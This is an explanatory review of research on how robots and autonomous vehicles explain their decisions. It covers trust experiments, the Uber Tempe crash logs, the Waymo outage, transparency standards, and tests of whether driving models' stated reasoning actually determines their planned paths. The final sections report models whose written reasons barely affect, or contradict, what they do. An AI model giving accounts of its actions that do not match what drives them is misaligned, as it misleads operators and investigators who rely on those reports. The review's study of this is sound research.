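People sometimes trust a machine more after getting an explanation, even when the machine is unreliable. Wang, Pynadath and Hill discuss an earlier study by Dzindolet and colleagues, in which people received a hand-written explanation before working with an automated aid. Their trust rose although the aid still made mistakes. The explanation worked rather like an excuse, because people learned that errors might occur but not how to identify them.

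The two-sensor explanation did not have this effect. Trust in the faulty robot was 4.28 with this explanation and 4.31 with none. One reason may be that people entered every building and learned at once whether the robot had been right. Without such feedback, a useless explanation might be harder to recognise. For example, an operator who sees the hospital robot stop may never find out whether the stop was necessary.

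The 2018 experiment also tested a message that gave no information about the next decision. After each mistake, some robots acknowledged the error and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This message had no significant overall effect on trust, compliance or correct decisions. Among robots that gave no confidence statement, the promise raised average trust from 2.86 to 3.13 on the seven-point scale, but the interaction behind this difference was only marginally significant. The robots didn't change during the mission, so better performance would not have justified a rise in trust.

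Researchers often propose stating uncertainty or listing raw evidence to reduce over-reliance, and these experiments support doing so under certain conditions. The robot's confidence must be lower when it is wrong, as it was in the scouting game because other sensors could contradict the camera. If sunlight on a polished floor gives the hospital robot a false reading and no second sensor covers the same spot, its confidence may stay high, and the operator would then hear a precise number that supports the mistake.

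Similarly, raw evidence gives the operator a reason to check only when the operator can compare it with something else. A scanner reading that conflicts with the camera image provides that reason, but a scanner reading alone does so only if the operator can see the corridor.

### State, reasons and projected outcomes

An operator who supervises several robots has less time to examine each recommendation. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues studied people managing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles through a computer interface. For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a second-choice plan. Each participant used the agent at three levels of transparency.

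The levels come from Chen and colleagues' Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency model. The first level covers the agent's current state, the second its reasoning and constraints, and the third its projected outcome. These roughly match the cue, the constraint and the predicted outcome of a short explanation, although a display of the agent's state can include many readings.

*Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) covers two interfaces, one for managing several robotic vehicles and one for soldiers working with a ground robot. It reports that overall team performance rose as transparency increased and that participants adjusted their trust more appropriately. This supports giving operators more than the robot's current state, but it doesn't show how much each type of information contributes. Each level in Chen's model builds on the one before, so a gain at the third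 level could come from the projection alone or from combining it with the reasons. Testing a projection without the reasons would help separate these possibilities.

Offering operators two plans can also reveal over-reliance if the second plan is sometimes better, because researchers can count the mistakes made by an operator who always accepts the first. DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, counted five experiments that varied the level of transparency and measured outcomes including performance, response time, workload and trust. Response time and workload matter for single actions because an explanation that takes ten seconds to read may improve a decision but delay it too long.

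### End-users: helping a robot that is stuck

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested which explanations help household users get a robot moving again when they don't know how it works. They simulated a one-armed robot moving objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot failed for six reasons, such as an object being out of reach or hidden from view, and each failure had one correct remedy.

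Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who already scored perfectly without explanations, leaving 70. Each person saw six failures without explanations, then 12 more under one of five conditions. The control group still received no explanation. The others received the failed action ("Robot could not find the object"), the action with its context ("because the object is hidden from view"), or either of these with the last successful step added. The researchers measured how much each person improved at naming the cause and choosing the remedy, using the F1 score, which penalises both wrong answers and missed ones.

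Explanations that included context helped people identify causes significantly more than explanations that gave only the failed action, or no explanation. Whether people received an explanation with context, one without it or none accounts for about 17% of the variation in their improvement, a figure calculated from the published test statistic. Explanations with context also improved people's choice of remedy compared with no explanation (p = 0.007), but Das and colleagues do not report a significant advantage over giving only the failed action.

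The result for remedies is more informative than the result for causes. An explanation that ends "because the object is hidden from view" already includes the cause, so asking people to identify it partly tests whether they read the explanation. To choose the remedy, they must also work out that something has to move.

Das and colleagues also conclude that mentioning the last successful step helps, but the evidence for including this history is weaker than the evidence for including context. For identifying causes, they report an overall F value of 3.36 across three groups, so the t value for any two groups can be at most about 2.6. They report a t value of 3.45 for history against no explanation, so the two figures cannot come from the same comparison.

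The group that received context and history improved significantly more at identifying causes than the group with no explanation, both for failures that people could see and for those hidden inside the robot's software. With hidden failures, it also improved more at choosing remedies (p = 0.044). This fits the idea that an explanation should supply what the listener lacks, since people can see that the milk is missing from a table but not that a controller has failed.

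The researchers then trained a neural network to write explanations with context and history. Its inputs included the names of nearby objects, distances, the robot's speed and the status of each action. The training data came from a simulated kitchen, and the test data from an office with different objects. Across ten trained versions, an average of 81.8% of outputs matched the correct sentence exactly. Some of the incorrect outputs gave the wrong cause, such as that a hidden object was too far away. A user who believed this would probably move the object closer when the problem was something in front of it.

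In a second experiment, with 41 people, explanations from the best version helped people identify causes significantly better than no explanation did. For remedies, the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the hand-written ones because they found no significant difference. With only 12 to 15 people per group, they could easily have missed a moderate difference. They also chose the best of the ten versions by its performance in the office simulations, then used office simulations in the experiment, so the network might do less well in a third building.

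Das and colleagues report only combined scores for correct and incorrect generated explanations. An exact test of over-reliance would compare people's choices after each kind. If people who heard a wrong cause chose worse remedies than people who heard no explanation, the average benefit would hide a serious risk.

### A warning before the car brakes

Drivers have much less time than someone helping a stationary robot. Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, put 64 university students in a driving simulator with automatic braking. About a second before the car braked for debris or a pedestrian, a voice told one group what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), another group the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

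The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. Only one differed significantly, the number of times the car went over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing went over the edge an average of 2.81 times, compared with 1.06 for those who also heard the reason, a large difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. Among drivers who did not hear "Car is braking", hearing the reason made no difference.

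"Car is braking" names no cue, constraint or predicted outcome. Koo and colleagues suggest that the message made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. If so, an explanation with almost no content caused a form of over-reliance. This is a guess, because the researchers did not measure attention or feelings of responsibility.

The evidence is also weaker than the paper's reported p < 0.01 suggests, because the test statistic, F(1, 60) = 6.92, corresponds to p ≈ 0.011. The researchers tested six driving measures, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons would require a p-value below about 0.008. The one significant result could be due to chance, even though the difference is large.

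Koo and colleagues write that people who heard both messages drove most safely but felt most anxious. The scores they published for feelings are hard to interpret, because they say higher scores are more positive but report a higher average for the condition they describe as least positive. Acceptance of the car was higher with a reason (24.32) than without one (21.35).

The car braked to avoid simulated hazards, so the experiment can't show whether "Obstacle ahead" helps a driver recognise false braking. The message might make the driver search for an obstacle that isn't there. A test would need to include some false alarms and record whether drivers pressed the accelerator or let the car stop in traffic.

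*A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) also focused on trust, using a robot that learned to open medicine bottles from human demonstrations. One part of the system predicts actions from touch, and another uses a grammar, a set of rules for the order of steps. An explanation based on touch can show forces that a camera would miss, while a symbolic explanation based on the grammar can show where an action fits in the sequence.

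Edmonds and colleagues examined which forms of explanation best foster trust. The scouting experiments show why studies of trust should also measure behaviour. People gave the faulty robot with confidence statements an average trust rating of 6.15, almost as high as the 6.39 for the perfect robot without explanations. The faulty robot was wrong one time in six, but people rejected most of its wrong advice, so the high rating may not mean they trusted it too much. They may have rated it highly because its confidence statements made it useful. A comparable behavioural test for the bottle-opening robot would be to have people predict its next action, ideally including occasions when it was about to fail.

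### Engineers: finding and fixing the fault

After each mission in the 2018 scouting experiment, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues asked the students which of the robot's components needed repair, a question that an engineer would need to answer. The faulty components were the units that processed sound and video. Students scored an average of 0.414 out of 1 without an explanation and significantly lower, 0.275, with confidence statements (p = 0.001).

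The students nevertheless rated their own understanding higher when the robot stated its confidence, with the average rising from 2.75 to 3.65 out of 7. "I am 78% confident" gives no information about cameras or microphones, so the students couldn't have learned from it what was broken. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues suggest that people who had a confidence figure used it to make decisions and stopped trying to diagnose the robot. Those without one had to work out for themselves when the robot failed.

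Self-reported and measured understanding can differ because people may answer the questionnaire based on how well the task went. A robot whose advice is easy to use may seem easy to understand. In the 2016 experiment, people said they understood the perfect robot better than the faulty one, although both used the same decision procedure. Asking them to name a faulty part or predict a future action would show how much they had learned.

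The same confidence statement raised correct decisions by 16 points and lowered the diagnosis score by about a third, which is direct evidence that a sentence can help with one decision and harm another. An operator choosing whether to wear protective gear should probably hear the confidence figure, while an engineer still needs the sensor readings. However, the students were not engineers, and they had to complete a mission before answering the repair question.

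*Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning*, by Brandão, Canal and colleagues, presents explanations that propose repairs. A motion planner is software that searches for a path from a starting position to a goal. Like the speed filter, one of their planners minimises a cost subject to constraints, but it does so for a whole path. If the planner fails, the explanation software applies the removal test to every combination of constraints.

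In one example, a robot could not reach a water tap. According to the explanation, the task would be possible if the limit on movement between successive points on the path were removed and the target were moved 0.15 m. This is easier to act on than "planning failed" because an engineer can make both changes and run the planner again. Testing combinations lets the software detect cases like this one, where removing one limit is not enough.

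There may be several ways to make a task possible, but the explanation gives only one. Brandão and colleagues choose it by balancing path cost, the number of constraints kept and the distance from the target, using weights set in advance. Different weights could lead to a different recommendation for the same failure. An engineer should treat the result as one possible repair, particularly if it involves removing a limit that protects people.

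The software can also report faults in the search. In one case, the planner failed because it began with a straight-line path from which it could not reach a valid solution, and another starting path solved the problem. In another, a user asked why a planner that searches by random sampling had not gone round the left side of a table. The software answered that the planner would have done so if it had been given 30 seconds instead of 10. An engineer could check this by running the planner several times, since a random search that finds a path within 30 seconds on one run may fail on the next.

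For the foil "why not approach the handle from the front?", the planner's explanation was that its chosen path had a lower cost, defined as the sum of squared movements between successive points on the path. An engineer who knows this definition can see that the path was chosen for its smaller movements, and can change the cost if a frontal approach matters more.

One way to fit explanations to the reader is *model reconciliation*, in which the software compares its model of the task with a model of what the person believes, then explains a difference that matters. Das and colleagues describe work by Chakraborti and colleagues on this approach, and related work by Sreedharan and colleagues that explains an impossible task through a simpler version of it. If an engineer knows the arm's reach but not the movement limit, the explanation can focus on the limit. This requires a reasonable model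 of what the engineer knows. If that model wrongly includes the limit, the explanation may omit the one fact that would lead to a repair.

To compare such explanations, researchers could plant known faults in a planner and divide engineers into groups that receive a standard error message, a fixed explanation or one fitted to their knowledge. They could time the repairs to see whether the explanation made the work faster. They would also need to count unnecessary changes and test the repaired robot on new tasks, because a quick repair can be a bad one. For example, an engineer could get the robot to the tap by deleting its speed limit, which would solve the planning problem but might make the kitchen less safe.

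## Deployed robots: field trials and incident records

Most participants in the experiments described so far read about a robot, watched a video of one or worked with a simulation. A robot in a public building has to explain unscripted decisions, often to people on their way somewhere else. Researchers have run few trials under these conditions. Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Robot Decisions and Beliefs*, mention a systematic review of how researchers measure people's understanding of robots that explain themselves. The only evaluation "in the wild" that the review found was their own.

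### A robot that greets visitors

In that trial, Love, Andriella and Alenyà, in *What Would I Do If...?*, placed a robot in the entrance hall of a university building for four days, eight hours a day. The robot tried to start conversations with people who came in. From its camera images, software estimated how far away each person was and whether they were looking at the robot, and combined these into an engagement score. It also produced a confidence value for how well it had detected the person's body. The robot then calculated

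> score = confidence × engagement

for each person and greeted the one with the highest score, provided that score was above a threshold. If nobody passed the threshold, it gave a general greeting, and if it saw nobody, it did nothing.

The causal model is a diagram of these dependencies. Distance and gaze determine engagement, and engagement and confidence determine the decision. To find an explanation, the software changes one variable, recalculates everything that depends on it, and looks for a value beyond which the decision always changes. It repeats this for every variable and every person in view.

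In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.5 and the robot detects Anna and Ben, each with a confidence of 0.9. Anna's engagement is 0.8 and Ben's is 0.6, so their scores are 0.72 and 0.54, and the robot greets Anna. It would have greeted Ben if Anna's engagement had been below 0.6, if its confidence in detecting her had been below 0.675, or if Ben's engagement had been above 0.8. The software picks one of these three decisive factors at random and puts it into a sentence template, saying, for example, that the robot addressed Person A "because they were looking at me".

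Choosing at random keeps the explanation short but ignores the foil. If Ben wonders why the robot did not greet him, the best answer is probably about Ben, and he will get it only by luck. Changing one variable at a time can also miss a joint cause. If the robot sees one person, with a confidence of 0.4 and an engagement of 0.4, raising either value to 1 gives a score of only 0.4, which is too low for a greeting, so the search finds no reason. The two speed limits in the hospital corridor present the same problem.

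When a visitor began using the robot's tablet, the tablet showed a picture of the robot's last decision with one of three texts, assigned at random. The control group read only what the robot had decided. A second group also read a reason, and a third read the reason and a counterfactual, such as whom the robot would have addressed if Person A had not been looking at it. All three groups then had to predict what the robot would do if another person, "Bob", were in the scene. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0. After excluding 23 people who had interacted with the robot before, Love and colleagues had 92 participants.

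| Text shown | People | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 30 | 0.06 |
| Decision and reason | 31 | 0.23 |
| Decision, reason and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 |

Guessing among the three decisions would average −0.33, so even people who received no reason did better than chance. Love and colleagues report that reasons significantly improved predictions and that adding a counterfactual cancelled the benefit. The published averages do not support either claim. The standard deviations are about 0.9, so the gap of 0.17 between the first two groups is less than one standard error. Differences between the three averages account for about 1% of the variation in scores, but the reported regression accounts for 7%. The averages and standard deviations imply that about 16 of the 31 people who read a reason answered correctly, compared with 14 of 30 in the control group and 13 of 31 in the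 counterfactual group. The regression may have coded the answers differently, but a difference of two or three people is weak evidence that either text helped or harmed.

The counterfactuals in the entrance hall only described whom else the robot might have greeted, and few visitors needed them. Love and colleagues suggest that they may have overloaded people, or given the impression that the robot had wanted to talk to someone else and settled for Person A. The trial therefore doesn't give designers a reason to drop conditions such as "I will resume full speed when they are 3 m away".

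Questions about distance had the highest average score, 0.37, while those about gaze, engagement and detection confidence averaged just below zero. People can see where someone is looking as well as how far away they are, but gaze questions scored no better than those about hidden quantities, so visibility may not explain the difference. The groups were too small to settle this.

Since the trial, Love and colleagues have extended the method to sequences of actions. Many robots use a *behaviour tree*, a branching structure of checks and actions, and the newer software builds much of its causal model directly from the tree. In another system, a language model chooses which explanation module should answer a question, and it chose correctly in 99.4% of test cases. They also use a language model to phrase the explanation but a causal model to find the cause, because this gave more accurate explanations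 than using the language model for both.

The largest remaining step is for explanations to express uncertainty. Love and colleagues want a robot to say "I thought you were frustrated" when it has only inferred this. Similarly, "I stopped because I thought there was an obstacle 0.7 m ahead" would be a better explanation of the false reading from the polished floor, because it allows that the corridor may be empty. The causal model would need realistic probabilities, which they suggest learning through simulation. They also plan to translate people's own questions into a fact and a foil, and to study longer conversations with follow-up questions.

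### Five weeks with nursing staff

Staff who work alongside a robot have weeks to learn how it behaves, whereas a visitor to an entrance hall may meet one only once. Gebellí, Garell and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Mental Models*, followed 31 nurses and nursing assistants in a rehabilitation unit where a robot patrolled patients' rooms day and night for five weeks. It sent an alert to their phones if it detected someone on the floor, a patient standing alone or a closed door that should have been open. It entered 7,656 rooms during the study.

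Staff could press a button marked "explain me more" during an alert. One explanation was that the robot had assumed the door was closed because it could not find a path into the room. Giving the cue behind the alert is useful because a trolley in an open doorway could presumably cause the same alert. But the software used a stored text for each type of alert instead of building the explanation from the particular decision, so the text could be wrong if the alert had an unusual cause.

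Gebellí and colleagues tested participants' understanding with six multiple-choice questions, such as how the robot detects a closed door and what to do when something blocks its way. After each question, participants rated how sure they were of their answer. The researchers scaled both measures from 0 to 1. With five options per question, guessing would give an average test score of 0.2.

A tutorial before the robot started work improved both measures for the topics it covered. Among the 19 people who answered before and after, the test score rose from 0.13 to 0.42 and self-rated understanding from 0.14 to 0.53. For topics the tutorial did not cover, self-rated understanding rose from 0.16 to 0.41, but the test score's increase from 0.24 to 0.30 was not significant.

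The gap between people's confidence and their test scores remained during the deployment. People who had used the system for more hours rated their understanding higher, even on topics they had no chance to learn about (a correlation of 0.30), but scored lower on tests of those topics (−0.40). On topics they could learn about, confidence rose strongly with use (0.62), but test scores barely did (0.10, not significant). Staff who had worked alongside the robot for at least a month still got most of the answers on these topics wrong, with an average score of 0.37.

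Many people whose confidence was moderate said they had guessed. Gebellí and colleagues suggest that becoming comfortable with the robot makes people feel they understand it in general, and that wrong beliefs persist because nothing corrects them. The scouting experiment also found a gap between self-reported and measured understanding after a few missions, but the gap in the rehabilitation unit persisted after weeks of real work.

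The study cannot show whether the explanation button helped, because there was no comparison group without it. About 15 people completed each round, though participation varied with shifts and holidays, and the correlations included several questionnaires from the same people. Someone who requested an explanation of door detection, for example, left the group that had no opportunity to learn about it. The heavy users who remained in that group were therefore people who had not asked, which may partly explain their low scores. Several questions were about operating the system, so the scores do not measure how well staff understood any single action.

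### The Tempe crash, reconstructed from logs

Accident investigators have more time and more data than someone standing beside a stopped robot. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before a test car killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's experimental self-driving software, with a human operator behind the wheel.

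Uber's software had separate stages for classifying objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's motion, and it recorded the output of each. These are the main changes in the record:

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the woman | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | No change for her |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | No change for her |
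| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change for her |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change for her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | No change for her |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No change for her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No change for her |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
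| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppresses braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

At 2.5 seconds, a faithful explanation would have been "I am not slowing for the bicycle because it is travelling along the next lane." Anyone looking at the road could have seen that this was wrong, but an engineer could still have learned from it that the sensors had detected something and the software had misinterpreted it.

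The sensory cue was faulty because the software kept changing its classification of a woman walking across the road. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as something that had just appeared, although she had been crossing for several seconds. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions after a label change.

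The predicted outcome was also wrong because of the goals the software assigned to each type of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the likely goal was to continue along that lane. For a pedestrian, the software had no goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. It could still have predicted a crossing from her movement if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one. Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough if the software still predicted that she would follow the lane. Uber fixed this by adding crossing outside a crosswalk to the possible goals for a pedestrian.

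By 1.2 seconds before impact, the software had detected the danger, and constraints determined its response. One rule suppressed braking for a second if avoiding a collision required deceleration above 7 m/s², or deceleration that increased faster than 5 m/s³. Uber had added this rule to prevent false alarms from causing violent manoeuvres. Another rule prevented maximum braking if it could make a crash less severe but not avoid it.

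The removal test shows that the car would have started braking hard with 1.2 seconds left only if both rules had been absent. Without the one-second suppression, the alert and gradual slowdown would have come a second earlier, but the other rule would still have prevented hard braking. If only that other rule had been removed, hard braking could have begun only in the last 0.2 seconds.

The limit on how quickly braking could build up also mattered. Judging from its recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m away 1.2 seconds before impact. A rough calculation suggests that braking at up to 7 m/s², building up at 5 m/s³, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to 30–35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced it to 20–25 mph. Uber also removed the suppression and allowed emergency braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

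The decisive factor therefore depends on the moment in question. The wrong prediction explains why the car did not brake 2.5 seconds before impact, and the braking rules explain its behavior in the last second. An explanation that cited only the suppression would be faithful for the last second but would omit the earlier errors that had left no time for ordinary braking.

Uber told investigators that its September 2018 software, run on the sensor data from the crash, would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and started braking with more than 4 seconds left. Uber ran this simulation itself, and the new version contained all the repairs along with other changes. The result supports the repairs taken together but does not show how much each one contributed.

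The operator received no alert when the suppression began, although the design relied on her to take over during that second. The first alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for her to act on even a perfect explanation. The NTSB also found that she had been streaming a video on her phone, and that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

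Uber supplied the data and a playback of the sensor readings, and its staff took part in the investigation. This gave the NTSB details that no bystander could have recorded, but a communication delay left it unclear whether the planned slowdown had begun before the operator took the wheel.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and investigators reconstructed one of those trips because someone died. Their table cannot show how often the software changed an object's label without consequences, or how many hard stops for false alarms the suppression prevented. An engineer would need records of uneventful trips to estimate either number and to judge how much unnecessary braking each repair might cause.

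### Waymo's cars at dark traffic lights

Outsiders can establish much less about a more recent case, because Waymo published an explanation without the logs. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled in the streets. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The outage produced so many requests that the replies fell behind, which contributed to the congestion.

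A single car might explain, "I have stopped because the traffic light is dark, and I am waiting for someone to confirm that I can go." This gives a sensory cue and a constraint, and would at least let a police officer know that the car was waiting for a reply.

But the dark light alone cannot explain why that car stopped, because Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Under Lipton's difference condition, the explanation must cite a difference between the cars that stopped and those that drove on. In its account, Waymo does not say what prompts a car to ask for confirmation. At a hearing reported by The Voice of San Francisco, Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, blamed the software's cautious approach to dark signals and the scale of the outage as it continued into the evening. His explanation covers the fleet but does not identify what made one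 car ask for help while another crossed.

Outsiders could verify many of the consequences. The city's emergency department counted 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders, and emergency staff waited on hold for 53 minutes at least once, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had called Waymo's chief executive after hearing that its cars were blocking emergency vehicles, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

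The cause is harder to check because a car waiting for a remote worker looks the same from the pavement as one that has lost its connection or is stuck behind another stopped car. To tell them apart, an investigator would need the times of each car's request, the reply and the next command to the motors. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo gave California's regulator neither a count of stalled cars nor a timeline. Local News Matters put the number at more than 1,500, but Waymo's published account gives no figure.

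People also disagreed about what needed fixing. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. On that view, Waymo needed a better plan for a surge in requests. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's governing board, questioned the reliance on remote workers in the Philippines. Jain replied that their location had made no difference. Records of waiting times by worker location would help settle that point.

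Waymo changed the constraint. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), Jain says the company can now notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, so cars at dark lights do not need to contact a remote worker. This makes the explanation partly testable, because if waiting for confirmation caused most of the stops, far fewer cars should stall in a similar outage. Observers could count stalled cars without seeing any logs, though fewer stalls could also result from Waymo taking cars off the road sooner.

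Remote confirmation can lead to a wrong action. The NTSB investigated a January 2026 case in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. A faithful explanation would have to include that answer, because "I passed because the bus's signals were off" would hide the source of the mistake. To check whether the answer was decisive, engineers could replay the scene with "Yes" and see whether the car stays stopped.

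According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Waymo had already recalled its vehicles in December, after Texas officials reported at least 19 illegal passes. If the remote worker's answer caused the January pass, Waymo would need to change how the worker sees the scene or how the car handles an answer that conflicts with its own sensors, in addition to improving bus detection.

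### What standards and law require

None of these companies had to give bystanders a short, immediate explanation. IEEE 7001-2021, a technical standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, describes this kind of explanation. It defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for different groups, including users, the public and accident investigators. For users, level 3 calls for a brief explanation of the system's latest action on request. At level 4, users can ask what the system would do in a hypothetical situation, and at level 5 it gives them a continuous explanation adapted to the user.

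The robot in the entrance hall came close to level 3, and visitors in its test had to answer the kind of question that a level 4 robot would answer for them. The standard does not specify which level a particular robot must reach. A level describes what the system offers, so an assessor would still need to check the explanations against the robot's logs and find out whether they help anyone.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems the Act classifies as high-risk to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can trace risky situations and monitor how the systems operate. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it properly. The instructions must also explain, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs.

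These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had moved them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Road vehicles come under separate approval rules, so Articles 12 and 13 would not apply directly to a robotaxi.

Neither article requires a robot to explain each action to the person in front of it. Article 12 also leaves open whether a log must include the alternatives and reasons that TRACE records. If the hospital robot logs only "stopped, 14:02:07", an engineer cannot tell whether a visitor was in the way or the wireless link had dropped. The log would need the distance reading, the state of the link, the active constraint and the command before and after the safety filter.

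## Intervention experiments: whether the action depends on the stated reason

A log can record that a car wrote "slow down for the pedestrian" and then slowed down, but not whether the pedestrian or the sentence affected its speed. With a speed filter, an engineer can test a rule's effect by deleting it and recomputing the action. A vision-language-action model (VLA) has no separate rule to delete, so researchers change the text or images it receives and measure how much the action changes.

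A text edit changes the model's reasoning trace, for example to "keep going, the crossing is clear", while keeping the images fixed. If the planned path stays the same, it did not depend on the edited sentence. An image edit removes the pedestrian from the camera images, and the model then runs again to generate both a new explanation and a new path. If the path stays the same, the pedestrian was not decisive.

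Editing the image and editing the text test different things. Suppose a car plans its path directly from the images while another part of the network describes what the car is doing. Rewriting the description would not change the path, but "I slowed for the pedestrian" would still be faithful if the car would not have slowed without her. The image edit is therefore the more direct test of why the car slowed. The text edit matters more to an engineer who hopes to correct the car's behaviour by correcting its text.

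### Why a text edit needs a paraphrase control

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, gave four driving models edited versions of their own reasoning text and had them plan the path again from the same images. The models were AutoVLA, two versions of Alpamayo, and ORION, whose planner receives a summary vector from the language model instead of the text.

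A network that reads text may react to any change in wording, even one that leaves the meaning alone. Manalu and colleagues therefore also gave each model a paraphrase of its reasoning and subtracted the effect of the paraphrase:

> d_T(s) = D(a_T(s), a_self(s))
>
> Δ_T(s) = d_T(s) − d_paraphrase(s)

Here, s is the scene and T is the edit. a_self is the path planned from the model's own text, and a_T is the path planned from the edited text. D is the average distance between corresponding points on the two paths. If reversing the stated decision moves the path by 0.9 m and a paraphrase moves it by 0.5 m, only 0.4 m counts as an effect of the change in meaning.

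An experiment in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (Oh and Lee, 2026) shows why text edits need a control. Oh and Lee trained vision-language models to watch driving videos and choose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. One model, which they had trained to consider how an accident could have been avoided, chose to stop or slow down in 69% of videos without an accident. The figure rose to 72.25% when they inserted text about a hazard, and to 78.75% when they inserted text unrelated to safety. The model was reacting to the extra text rather than to the hazard, but without the unrelated text for comparison, the first increase would have looked like a small response to the warning.

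The paraphrase control has its own weakness, because it subtracts distances without accounting for direction. If a paraphrase moves the path 0.5 m to the left and a reversed decision moves it 0.5 m to the right, Δ is zero even though the two paths are a metre apart. A Δ near zero is therefore weaker evidence that meaning has no effect than it appears.

### How far rewritten reasons moved the path

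Manalu and colleagues edited the text in five ways. Two edits removed all of it, either by deleting it or by replacing it with meaningless filler of the same length. The other three replaced only the decision, using one from another scene, a language model's reversal of the original ("nudge right" for "nudge left", for example), or a negation from a fixed template.

They compared the results with how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. These are the average effects as a percentage of that distance, calculated from their published figures:

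| Model and test set | Text deleted | Filler | Decision from another scene | Decision reversed | Decision negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 19 | 17 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 26 | 17 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 7 | 8 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 7 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 3 |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0 | 3 | 14 | 19 | 18 |

On both test sets, removing AutoVLA's text changed its planned path more than changing the text's content did. The model evidently needs some text before it plans a path, but the decision stated in that text has little influence on the path. For ORION, reversing the stated decision had no more effect than paraphrasing the text.

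Alpamayo-1.5 shows nearly the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning moved the path no further than paraphrasing it did, but all three changes to the decision moved the path substantially, by up to 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras. A test that only deleted the text would have missed this influence. One likely reason is that the path generator can still determine the action from the images when the text is missing, whereas a reversed decision conflicts with those images.

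The figure of 19.46% corresponds to an average shift of 0.64 m along the path. At the end of the path the shift was 2.1 m, or about 23% of the camera effect. Whether that is weak depends on the edit. A car travelling at 10 m/s covers 30 m in three seconds, but if it brakes at 4 m/s² it stops after 12.5 m. If the sentence was changed from "keep going" to "stop" and the car followed it, the path would therefore end 17.5 m short of the original. A change from "nudge left" to "nudge right" might require a shift of only a metre. Comparing each shift with the one expected if the car fully followed the edited sentence would be more informative than comparing it with the shift caused by blank cameras.

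An average can also hide large differences between scenes. A mean of 0.64 m could come from a shift of that size in every scene, or from a shift of 6.4 m in one scene out of ten and none in the others. In the second case, the sentence would have affected only a few of the actions, and someone asking about a single action needs to know whether it was one of them.

### When the statement matches the path anyway

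Manalu and colleagues also checked unedited outputs. For every scene in which the text stated that the car would move left or right, they recorded whether the planned path ended on that side.

| Model and test set | Scenes that matched | Distance between typical "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 187 of 202 | 7.06 m |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 66 of 74 | not given |
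| Alpamayo-R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 59 of 121 | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo-1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 71 of 155 | 0.01 m |

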